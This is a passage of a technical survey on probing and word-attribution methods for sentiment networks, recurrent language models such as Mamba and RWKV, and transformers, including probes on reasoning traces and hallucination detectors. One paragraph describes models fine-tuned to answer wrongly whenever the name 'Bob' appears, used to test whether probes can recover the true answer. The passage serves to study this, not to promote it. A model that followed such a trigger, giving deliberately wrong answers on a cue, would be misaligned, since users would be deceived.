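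The large effects in the table also need caution, because BERT's vectors have only 768 entries and removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the method could not show that BERT used the property.

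Mean projection gave clearer results. It removes one direction per class, running from the mean of all the other vectors to the mean of that class. For detailed parts of speech, removing 45 directions this way lowered word accuracy from 94.12 to 65.39 percent, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.85. LEACE, which provably removes all linearly decodable information about a property, gave similar results. These results are much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, though the effect is about 29 points instead of the 82 in the original study. To remove the distinction between positive and negative reviews, mean projection needs only one direction, the difference between the two class means.

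Belinkov contrasts the conclusion from the LSTM nudge, that probes can identify features the network uses, with the conclusion from the BERT study, that they don't always do so. These can both be true. In a sentiment network, removing the modifier subspace changed how the network handled "not", which is good evidence that the network uses those directions.

A null result is harder to interpret, because another part of the state may hold a copy of the property, or the network may read it in a nonlinear way that the removal left intact. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT sometimes recovered a property after its removal from an earlier one. A recurrent network could likewise recover it at the next word, so the removal has to be repeated at every step. In an LSTM, it has to cover both h_t and c_t. Positive results are also uncertain, because removal can take correlated properties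 with it or leave the network in a state that no real text produces.

### Are probe directions causes in newer models?

Several studies from 2026 find similar gaps in transformers between what probes can decode and what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket. Probes could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task. Removing the probes' directions on those versions did not lower accuracy. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the attention link to the bracket that needed closing, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

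Sharma and colleagues found in further experiments that those directions help determine where the attention goes, so calling them "unused" would still be too strong. The finding also doesn't transfer directly to recurrent networks. A transformer can retrieve information about an earlier word through attention, but a one-directional recurrent network can use that information only through its state. The information must therefore be somewhere in the state, though not necessarily along the probe's direction.

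*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones in a language model. It splits the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights rarely changed the model's behaviour. Choosing features by how active they were as well as by how they matched the weights changed it nearly three times as often, in 17.6 percent of cases. This makes sense because a feature with a large weight contributes nothing while it is inactive.

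Removing the direction a probe has found can shift the output the opposite way from what was expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a language model with 160 million parameters at a stage of training when it scores below chance on a two-way choice. A linear probe could detect from the model's state whether a word was a repetition. If the probe's direction caused the wrong choices, removing it should have raised accuracy. Accuracy instead fell from 31.7 to 29.0 percent, and to 23.0 percent when the researchers subtracted four times as much. Before intervening with a sentiment probe, it is therefore sensible to predict which way the output should move.

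### When a probe fails

A low probe score may only mean that the text so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the property. Belinkov describes using upper bounds, such as a separate model trained to predict the property directly from the text. On IMDB, the best transformer that Maystre and colleagues trained reached about 65 percent after four tokens, so a probe that scores 62 percent at that point has missed very little.

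The information may also be present in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose one entry of the state stores three symbols, each 1 or -1, at decreasing scales:

h = a_1 + a_2/2 + a_3/4

The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second is 1 when h is 1.75, 1.25, -0.25 or -0.75, and -1 when h is 0.75, 0.25, -1.25 or -1.75. A linear probe can only set one threshold on h, so it gets at most six of the eight cases right for the second symbol and five for the third. All three symbols are still easy to recover one at a time, because subtracting each symbol's contribution from h leaves a remainder whose sign gives the next symbol.

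The small GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences use a code of this kind. At 64 entries, neither a linear probe nor one with hidden layers could decode the whole sequence at once. A recurrent probe succeeded only if it received each decoded symbol before producing the next. A probe built for this code was 98 percent accurate. A researcher with only the first two probes might have concluded that the network had forgotten a sequence it could repeat almost perfectly.

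In GRUs with 1,024 entries, however, replacing the directions assigned to a position always changed the output as predicted, so the linear hypothesis was right for these larger networks. But an intervention based on scale also worked in them 94 percent of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this intervention can imitate the way the large networks close their gates. A successful intervention therefore doesn't rule out every other description of the code. The researchers tested only GRUs on an artificial task, and whether larger language models use such codes is an open question.

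Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one. That seems right if a strong probe fails with plenty of data while a model trained on the text succeeds. A single linear probe's failure is less convincing, because the probe might have too little data, too strong a penalty or the wrong form.

If a sentiment network with a linear readout classifies reviews accurately, then at least one linear function of its last state, the readout itself, does so too. A linear probe that fails to classify the same reviews from those states has therefore been badly fitted. This doesn't follow for states in the middle of a review, or for properties the readout doesn't measure, such as whether the network has read a "not" but hasn't yet reached the word it negates. In those cases, there may be no linear function that works.

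### The network's own readout

We know without an experiment that the network uses the readout's direction after the last word, because the logit w·h + b determines its answer. We can apply the same formula at earlier words, but the network never does so in normal operation. It passes the whole state to the next step, and later steps may use that state differently than the readout does.

The linear approximation shows what can go wrong. If δ is a small change in the state after word t, its effect on the final logit after word T is

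w·J_T J_{T-1} ... J_{t+1} δ

where each J describes how the next state responds to a small change in the current one. An early reading measures only w·δ. In the earlier toy network, whose readout is the first of two entries, a change of (0, 1) shows up only over the next few words. A change of (1, -1) does the reverse. It raises the reading by 1 immediately, but half of that is gone after the next word and almost all of it after ten. An early reading of this network therefore misses a change that matters and shows one that doesn't.

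The readout can also omit information that the state contains. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a language model's yes-or-no answers about cause and effect with the output of a linear probe on the same run. The probe could recover the direction of causation in cases where the answers did not express it. The sentiment curve that stays nearly flat at "not" is a similar case.

Early readings are probably more trustworthy in networks trained on sentiment than in the toy example, because the line that stores the running total is closely aligned with w. A researcher can check this by adding a small amount along w to the state at word 50 and letting the network read the rest of the review. If the final logit changes by about the same amount, the early reading measures something the network carries through to its answer. If the change fades, the reading at word 50 was partly temporary. Changes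 of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

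## Does a jump in the curve show which word caused it?

The changes in a sentiment curve look like a division of credit among the words. If s_0 is the logit before the first word and s_T the logit after the last, then

s_T - s_0 = (s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + ... + (s_T - s_{T-1})

because all the values in between cancel. Every word gets a share of the verdict, and the shares add up exactly. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write each share as w·(h_t - h_{t-1}) and call this the naive approach.

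Some invented readings show what is wrong with it. The network starts at 0 and reads "This movie is not awesome":

| Word | This | movie | is | not | awesome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | -1.5 |
| Change | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | -0.2 | -1.6 |

The fall of 1.6 occurs at "awesome", although "not" makes that word count against the film. Each change in the curve measures only the effect of adding one more word, and a negation has most of its effect at later words.

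Suppose the same network ends at 1.9 on "This movie is awesome". Then "awesome" adds 1.6 without "not" and subtracts 1.6 with it, and no single number describes its effect. There are several reasonable ways to assign credit for the fall of 1.8 between "This movie is" (0.3) and the full sentence (-1.5):

| Way of giving credit | "not" | "awesome" | Their combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the curve | -0.2 | -1.6 | |
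| Effect of each word's presence in the full sentence | -3.4 | -1.6 | |
| Average over both orders of adding the words | -1.8 | 0 | |
| Each word alone, then the combination | -0.2 | 1.6 | -3.2 |

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a word's average contribution over the orders in which the words can be added. "Not" contributes -0.2 when added first and -3.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is -1.8. All the rows are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

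### What would change without the word?

The most direct method is to remove a word and run the network again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measure a word's importance as

(L_without - L) / L

averaged over the texts that contain it. L is the loss, -log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their reported scores follow this one.)

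In networks trained on the Stanford treebank, "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a simple RNN. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words. They may be right, but the ratio used for these scores exaggerates the differences between the networks. If the prediction is confident and stays confident, the ratio is about e^d - 1, where d is the fall in the logit, so the three scores would correspond to falls of about 4.7, 3.5 and 1.5.

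A negative score means the network did better without the word. One review labelled negative reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing "revelatory" cut the loss by 90 percent.

The same formula works for single entries of a vector. In networks that label words with properties such as part of speech, one entry of the input vectors mattered far more than the rest. When Li, Monroe and Jurafsky removed it and retrained the network, another entry became the most important, and removing both before retraining didn't lower accuracy. Erasure therefore shows what a trained network relies on, which may be more than the task requires.

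Erasure can also miss a word that matters. If a review calls the food both "awful" and "disgusting", removing either word may change little because the other remains. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore trained a second model to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. When removing n words changed the label, the model received a reward of 1/n, so it received more for removing fewer words.

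### Which words led to the final verdict?

The naive shares have another fault, which is that they blame later words for the network's forgetting. Let a GRU with a single entry hold 1 after "awesome" and keep 90 percent of it at each of two neutral words. The readings are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the neutral words get -0.10 and -0.09. Du and colleagues correct this with

credit of word t = w·[(h_t - α_t h_{t-1}) α_{t+1} ... α_T]

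where α_t is the fraction of each entry that the network keeps at word t, and the products run entry by entry. In the example, "awesome" now gets 0.81 and the neutral words get 0.

They tested the correction on 99 short Yelp reviews that contained both positive and negative adjectives, by checking whether the positive adjectives scored higher than the negative ones. For a GRU, they did in 55.6 percent of reviews with the naive shares, little better than chance, and in 87.9 percent with the corrected shares. For an LSTM, the figure was 83.8 percent with both.

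Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already made a similar correction for LSTMs. The final cell state is a sum with one term per word, namely the material added at that word, scaled by every later forget gate. Let a_j be the sum of the first j terms. The factor for word j is

exp( w·[o_T (tanh(a_j) - tanh(a_{j-1}))] )

where o_T is the last output gate. A factor of 2 doubles the odds of a positive review.

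Murdoch and Szlam then looked for phrases with consistently high factors, ranked them, and classified each review by the highest-ranked phrase it contained. This classifier scored 86.5 percent on Yelp, compared with 95.3 for the LSTM. Leaving out the forget gates lowered the Yelp score to 81.2 but slightly raised the score on the Stanford treebank. Some errors came from ignoring context, as when the classifier counted "witty dialogue" as positive in a review that complains about how the film treats its witty dialogue.

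Both corrections still attribute the jump to "awesome" rather than "not". They credit each word with everything that enters the state at its step, even though the gates and the new material also depend on earlier words. Du and colleagues also score whole phrases, citing "not dislike" as an example of what word scores miss. But adding up their word scores over a phrase gives exactly their phrase score, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total for "not awesome" may be right, but it contains no separate term for the combination.

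### Tracing the verdict backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the final score, but it works backwards from the output. If an entry z_j is a weighted sum of inputs z_i, each input receives the share

R_j · z_i w_ij / z_j

of that entry's relevance R_j, with a small constant added to keep the denominator away from zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and -1 to a value of 2, a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and -1.

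An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) give all the relevance to the signal. They argue that the gate has already had its effect by determining how much of the signal gets through.

In their bidirectional LSTM, this rule gave "not" a score whose sign depended on the words after it. When the scores measured evidence for "very negative", "n't" got a negative score before "waste" and a positive one before "funny". We might have expected the rule to miss negation, since "not" can act through the gates.

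Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, later averaged the scores over many short phrases. In this table, "good" stands for a group of positive words, and the other words stand for similar groups. Positive scores support the class that the network predicted:

| Phrase | Predicted class | Average scores, in word order |
|---|---|---|
| not good | Negative | 2.5, -1.4 |
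| not very good | Negative | 2.74, -0.34, -2.00 |
| very good | Very positive | 1.1, 4.5 |
| very bad | Very negative | 0.8, 4.3 |

So the negative prediction is attributed to "not", and "good" counts as evidence against it, much as a person would explain the phrase. But half of the network processes the phrase from right to left, with "good" before "not", so the result may not hold for a one-directional LSTM. The researchers also selected the phrases based on the network's predictions, so the averages describe negations that it handled as expected.

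The scores can also help explain errors. The network rated "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the scores suggested that "fails" had overshadowed "never". The network did react to "never" in "never engages us".

### What does a phrase contribute by itself?

Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, splits each state into two parts:

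h_t = β_t + γ_t

Here β_t comes only from a chosen phrase, and γ_t contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is w·β_T.

To split a product, the method multiplies it out and sorts the terms. Suppose "awesome" supplies new material worth 2, and the input gate would be 0.9 but "not" lowers it by 0.8. The cell state then gains

(0.9 - 0.8) × 2 = 1.8 - 1.6 = 0.2

For the phrase "awesome", the 1.8 goes into β and the -1.6 goes into γ, because the -1.6 involves "not". For "not awesome", both terms go into β. Subtracting the scores of the separate words from the score of the phrase leaves -1.6, which is the interaction between the two words.

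The tanh function can't be multiplied out, so the method averages over orders, as the Shapley value does. The phrase's share of tanh(β + γ) is

½ [tanh(β) - tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) - tanh(γ)]

In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while the older methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for treebank reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and erasure 0.58. The per-word factors scored 0 because they tended to rate the negative phrases above the positive ones.

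The interaction scores also separated negations such as "isn't a bad film" from those such as "isn't very interesting". The erasure scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

Murdoch and colleagues treat a negative score for "favorite" as a mistake, which it is if the score is supposed to measure what the word contributes by itself. But if the score is supposed to measure the effect of erasing the word, a negative score is correct when removing "favorite" would make the text less negative. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect for "not interesting", where erasure gives "interesting" a negative score.

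They also point out that contextual decomposition scores still depend on the rest of the sentence, because γ appears in the formula for tanh. With β = 1, the phrase's share is 0.76 if γ is 0 but 0.40 if γ is 2. Their alternative replaces the neighbouring words with samples from a language model, measures the effect of erasing the phrase for each sample, and averages the results.

On an LSTM trained without phrase labels, the sampled scores had a correlation of 0.565 with human ratings of treebank phrases, compared with 0.490 for plain erasure and 0.473 for contextual decomposition. Running the LSTM on the phrase alone gave 0.559, so a researcher who wants the network's score for "not awesome" by itself can get most of the benefit of sampling by running the network on just those two words.

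### Do the methods find the right words?

Checking whether a method picks the same words as people is an uncertain test, because a network may use words that people wouldn't. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appeared 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. One method marked the name as evidence for electronics, probably correctly, but the human annotator had not.

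Arras and colleagues object for a similar reason to comparing an LSTM's word scores with bag-of-words weights, which ignore context. In their 2019 comparison, they used a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden entry, on sequences of numbers. Each input vector had two entries. Two of the numbers appeared in the first entry and all the others in the second, and the LSTM had to subtract the later of those two from the earlier one. A correct explanation should credit the first number with its own value and the second with minus its value:

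| Method | Correlation with the first number | Correlation with the second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | -1 | 100% |
| Relevance propagation | 0.985 | -0.993 | 99.3% |
| Erasure | 0.990 | -0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | -0.259 | -0.500 | 49.4% |

When the task was to add the numbers instead, all three methods were nearly perfect. Arras and colleagues suggest that erasure fails at subtraction because the LSTMs were never trained on sequences with a number missing, and that contextual decomposition poorly approximates gates that are nearly closed or fully open.

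The winning form of relevance propagation was their own, but the method also did badly when they divided the relevance equally between gate and signal. The correlations were then only 0.077 and -0.289, so the good result depends on the rule for gates. The task is also easier than negation in one respect, because the two numbers contribute separately to the answer and there is no combined effect to divide between them.

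The gap was much smaller on real sentences. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from correctly classified treebank sentences, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measured how much accuracy fell. On a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by erasure is 100, relevance propagation reached 97 and contextual decomposition 92. The test favours erasure because both delete words.

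Poerner and colleagues avoided both deletion and human labels. In one test, they shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews into new texts of ten sentences and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a review with the predicted label. In the other, the network predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should have been the subject. These are the success rates:

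| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Subject, GRU | Subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 69% | 70% | 27% | 27% |
| Erasing one word | 80% | 74% | 91% | 86% |
| Per-word factors | 79% | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Relevance propagation | 92% | 91% | 90% | 86% |

Relevance propagation was the most consistent of these. Erasing one word did only slightly better than chance on the Yelp LSTM, perhaps because several sentences supported the same classification. Per-word factors did well on LSTMs, but Poerner and colleagues advise against them because the factors track only what the network adds to its memory and miss what passes through the gates. The researchers didn't test contextual decomposition, and neither of their tests targets negation.

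Relevance propagation also takes little compute. It needs one forward and one backward pass for a whole review, while erasing each word in turn takes 175 extra runs for a 175-word review.

A researcher can check any method's choice of word by changing the text. An LSTM trained by Du and colleagues classified "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic" as the start of a negative review with 99.97 percent confidence. Their scores pointed to "terribly", and replacing it with "extremely" or "very" made the prediction strongly positive. Testing a negation takes more than one replacement. To find out whether "not" caused the fall at "awesome", we need the network's readings with both words, with each alone, and with neither.

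## Does the method work on newer recurrent models and on transformers?

Most of the evidence on word-by-word probes comes from LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers. Newer recurrent language models, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, have dozens of layers, each with its own state, which is often a matrix instead of a vector. Probes still work on these models, but a researcher can attach one to either the recurrent state or the layer's output, and the two can give different word-by-word curves.

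### Where newer recurrent models keep the past

A Mamba layer updates its state h_t and computes an output y_t as follows:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The layer computes A_t, B_t and C_t from x_t alone, where x_t is the vector it receives for the current token. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) explains that the main control is a gate value, Δ_t. A high value nearly resets the state in favour of the current token, and a low value preserves the old state. For an entry with a decay rate of 1, the layer keeps e^(-Δ_t) of the old value, which is 99 percent at Δ_t = 0.01 and 5 percent at Δ_t = 3.

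xLSTM and recent versions of RWKV store a matrix. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) gives the general form:

S_t = S_{t-1} W_t + v_t k_tᵀ

W_t determines how much of the old matrix is kept. The second term stores the content v_t under the key k_t, a vector that acts as a label. To read the matrix, the layer multiplies it by a query vector computed from the current token. Suppose "awful" stores the content -3 under the key (1, 0). If the next word has the query (0, 1), it retrieves 0, and if the word after that has the query (1, 0), it retrieves -3. A probe on the output would show the criticism disappearing and coming back, although the matrix held it throughout.

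As in a stacked LSTM, the states of all the layers together hold everything the model retains of the past. Each Mamba layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens and has its own state (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*). Besides its matrix, xLSTM carries a normaliser vector and a number that controls the scale of the input gate (*Tiled Flash Linear Attention*, 2025). A change in that number can rescale the whole matrix, so the output of a probe on the matrix alone could jump when nothing of interest has happened.

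A linear probe on a matrix gives every entry a weight and adds up the results. If P is the matrix of weights and W_t is a single forget factor f_t, the logit is

b + Σ_s (f_{s+1} ... f_t) v_sᵀ P k_s

This is a running total with one gradually fading term per word. In the GRU, "not" changed the state, which changed the effect of "awesome". That can't happen within a single layer here, because v and k for "awesome" depend only on the vector the layer receives for that word. For "not" to change that effect, a lower layer or Mamba's convolution must first add information about "not" to that vector. So we expect a probe on the lowest layer's state to handle negation badly even if the model as a whole handles it well.

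### Do tools made for transformers transfer?

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), the longer first version of the same study, compared recurrent models with transformers of similar size. Its probes took as input the token vector, also called the residual stream, a running vector for the current token to which each layer adds its output.

They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and a transformer called BTLM-3B on eleven question-answering tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes for the correct answer on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", where the model's own output was supposed to be wrong. These are the average AUCs:

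| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between class means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Probes worked at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer. On the sentiment task, logistic regression reached 0.97 on Mamba and 0.96 on the transformer, but it was near chance in both models on two of the arithmetic tasks. Almost half of Mamba's average lead with logistic regression comes from multiplication (0.83 against 0.48), so I wouldn't read much into that lead.

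The same study tested steering, which adds to the model's vectors the average difference between examples with and without some behaviour. On Mamba, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 on BTLM. Steering also worked through the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues added a "use French" direction to RWKV's state once, before the reply began, and the model wrote its story in French. This is a single sample, but it fits the idea that a change to the state persists as later tokens arrive. Steering the state and the token vector together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a changed token vector already alters the state.

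### Probing the recurrent state itself

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained sentiment probes on Mamba-130M, a small frozen model. On the two-class Stanford treebank, a probe on the average of the outputs over all tokens scored 84.4 percent, and a probe on the last layer's final recurrent state scored 79.0 percent. On IMDB, the probe on averaged outputs scored 87.2 percent, slightly less than a bag-of-words model usually gets. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

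Wagh and Singh conclude that the raw state is a poor place to probe. When tested on whether it could identify grammatical sentences, the state probe labelled all 1,043 sentences grammatical. The states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions. They infer that the probe's input was effectively constant.

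That inference is too strong. The states (100, 1) and (100, -1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet the second entry separates them perfectly. A probe with constant input would score about 50 percent on the treebank, but this probe scored 79. The researchers averaged each group of 16 state entries into one number before probing, which can erase information, since the groups (1, -1) and (-1, 1) both average to 0. A fairer test would subtract the mean state, rescale each entry and probe the whole matrix. Such a probe needs a strong regularization penalty, because each layer's state has tens of thousands of entries.

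Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found much more in the state with a method that needs no labels. They measured how small changes in a state affect the model's final-layer vectors, averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, and used the result to translate any state into a ranking of words. They applied the same method to the token vectors and checked whether each ranking contained a concept that the model needed but that didn't appear in the prompt.

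In one example, Mamba-2 processes the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern ...". In the state of one middle layer, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the token vectors, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer over the words "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token. A curve based on the token vectors alone would suggest that the model no longer stored the city during those words.

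On a scale where 1 means that the method always ranks the right concept first, these are some of the scores for Mamba-2:

| Task | Token vector | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an unstated step | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Sometimes a concept is readable in the token vectors but not in the state. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the token vectors near the end but never entered the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly. The concept might be in the state in a form that this method can't translate, or the model might compute it only at the end.

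Wang and Reid also edited the states and token vectors. In Mamba-2, their best method brought a chosen word into the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. But when the model had to use the new concept to answer a question, it often output the concept itself instead of the answer. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both the state and the token vectors produced it in none. So a direction can control which word the model outputs without working as a step in its reasoning.

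Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by giving them a name, then a long phone book, and asking for that person's number. The models only had to store one entry because the name came first, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

To find out why, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the flattened states at later entries. The probes recovered the right profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry had been marked. Without the mark, a probe on the token vector could not reliably identify the relevant entry until nearly ten layers in, and the gates took several more layers to reflect this. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed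 it. Changing the gates at just the ten digits of the number could raise accuracy almost to 100 percent or reduce it almost to zero.

For sentiment, this suggests that a word like "awful" should be easy to store, because it is relevant by itself. Praise for a different film may be harder to handle, since the model has to use earlier text to discount it. A probe on a low layer could then show a rise in predicted positive sentiment that higher layers correct.

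### Transformers can look back

In a transformer, a token's vector passes up through the layers but not along the text. Information moves between tokens through attention. At each layer, the current token receives

Σ_s α_s v_s

which is a weighted sum over itself and all earlier tokens. The vector v_s is content computed from token s, and the weights α_s add up to 1. The model keeps the material for these sums in a cache that grows with the text.

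A review might open with "The food was awful", describe the car park for forty words, then continue with "Overall". A transformer's vectors at the car-park words may contain no trace of "awful". At "Overall", the model can attend mostly to "awful", and the probe's reading falls. A flat or falling curve in a transformer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost information. In a one-directional recurrent network, however, information that has disappeared from the complete state can't come back.

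Zhou and colleagues found that in transformers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word in the early and middle layers. The model then builds a representation of the negated concept and moves it to the last token. Unlike a GRU, a transformer doesn't have to carry the negation through its states at each word between "not" and the negated word.

Hybrid models combine both routes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, describes a model that alternates recurrent layers with attention over a limited window of recent tokens. In such a model, neither the recurrent states nor the current token's vector contains the whole past. Wang and Reid didn't read the attention cache of Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid from NVIDIA, so their results for it don't cover the whole past.

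After an 80-word list, probes could read about seven earlier words from the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, but only about two from the token vectors of Pythia, a transformer. Pythia could still have reached the other words through attention, so this comparison may understate its memory.

### Combining readings across tokens

Since one token's vector may not contain the relevant information, many probes for transformers combine readings from several tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options, including the mean, the maximum, the highest average over any short window, and a weighted sum with learned attention weights. The choice changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the readings are 4 at the second token, -4 at the eighth, and 0 elsewhere:

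| Curve | After token 2 | After token 7 | After token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest token only | 4 | 0 | -4 |
| Mean so far | 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Maximum so far | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A maximum can never fall as the text continues. This suits an alarm for dangerous content, but not a sentiment curve, which has to drop when praise turns to complaints. The mean responds less and less to each new word.

Attention weights are more flexible, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention-weighted probes gave too many alarms on long inputs, and replaces the weighted average with a maximum.

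A probe fitted at one token position may also work poorly at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions for sentiment and truthfulness, fitted at the last token of a text, to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than using only the last token in all six comparisons, with AUC up to 0.10 lower for truthfulness. The study didn't test directions fitted on all tokens, which might have done better, as they did for whole transformers trained on IMDB.

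### Following an answer as it forms

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and a probe can try to predict the final answer after each step. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. The probe's target was the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct, just as the target for a review is the network's own final verdict.

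Linear probes on a single token's vector performed near chance, but probes with learned attention weights over all the tokens so far succeeded. The researchers trained the attention probes on reasoning cut off at random points so they would work at any length. The resulting curve doesn't measure what the latest vector contains, because the probe can also use earlier tokens.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also suggests that a single vector is often not enough. Copying the vector of one reasoning token into a run without reasoning produced the right answer only 17 percent of the time on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

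Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and prompts the model for its answer immediately. This is the closest equivalent to applying a recurrent classifier's readout early, except that the model can use attention to access all the earlier text. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, both methods could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could predict it from the reasoning text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually. This agreement makes it less likely that the probe was computing the answers itself.

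Individual curves can also show the probe's predicted answer changing. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90 percent before the probe switched to another answer, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3 rather than Python 2. But across many questions, such shifts didn't consistently come before or after the model wrote that it was reconsidering.

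The probes were trained on MMLU questions but remained well calibrated on GPQA. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 percent saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. Both sets have four answer options per question, so GPQA is a fairly easy test of how well the probes work on unfamiliar text.

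Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also studied questions with open answers. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and located the largest jump in its confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B on a set of mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the confidence curve looked more like a step than a slope. They included only cases where reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, which excluded many flatter curves.

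They then trained probes on the mathematics problems to detect when the model had settled on its answer. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe responded within two sentences after the jump in 92 percent of familiar cases and in 69 to 97 percent of cases on three unfamiliar sets of problems. It responded too early in 6 percent of the familiar cases and 3 to 20 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A probe for Gemma 4 did better on the unfamiliar sets (98 to 99 percent) than on the familiar one (62 percent), so results on familiar problems don't reliably predict results on others.

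### Detecting false details token by token

A probe can work from a single token's vector when the property it detects belongs to the words at that point. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Another language model with web search supplied the labels, and a human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels.

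An invented detail often spans several tokens, and only some of them may reveal the error. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be in the last two digits. The training loss therefore combined a term for every token with a term for the probe's highest reading in each name or date, and the researchers scored each detail by its highest reading.

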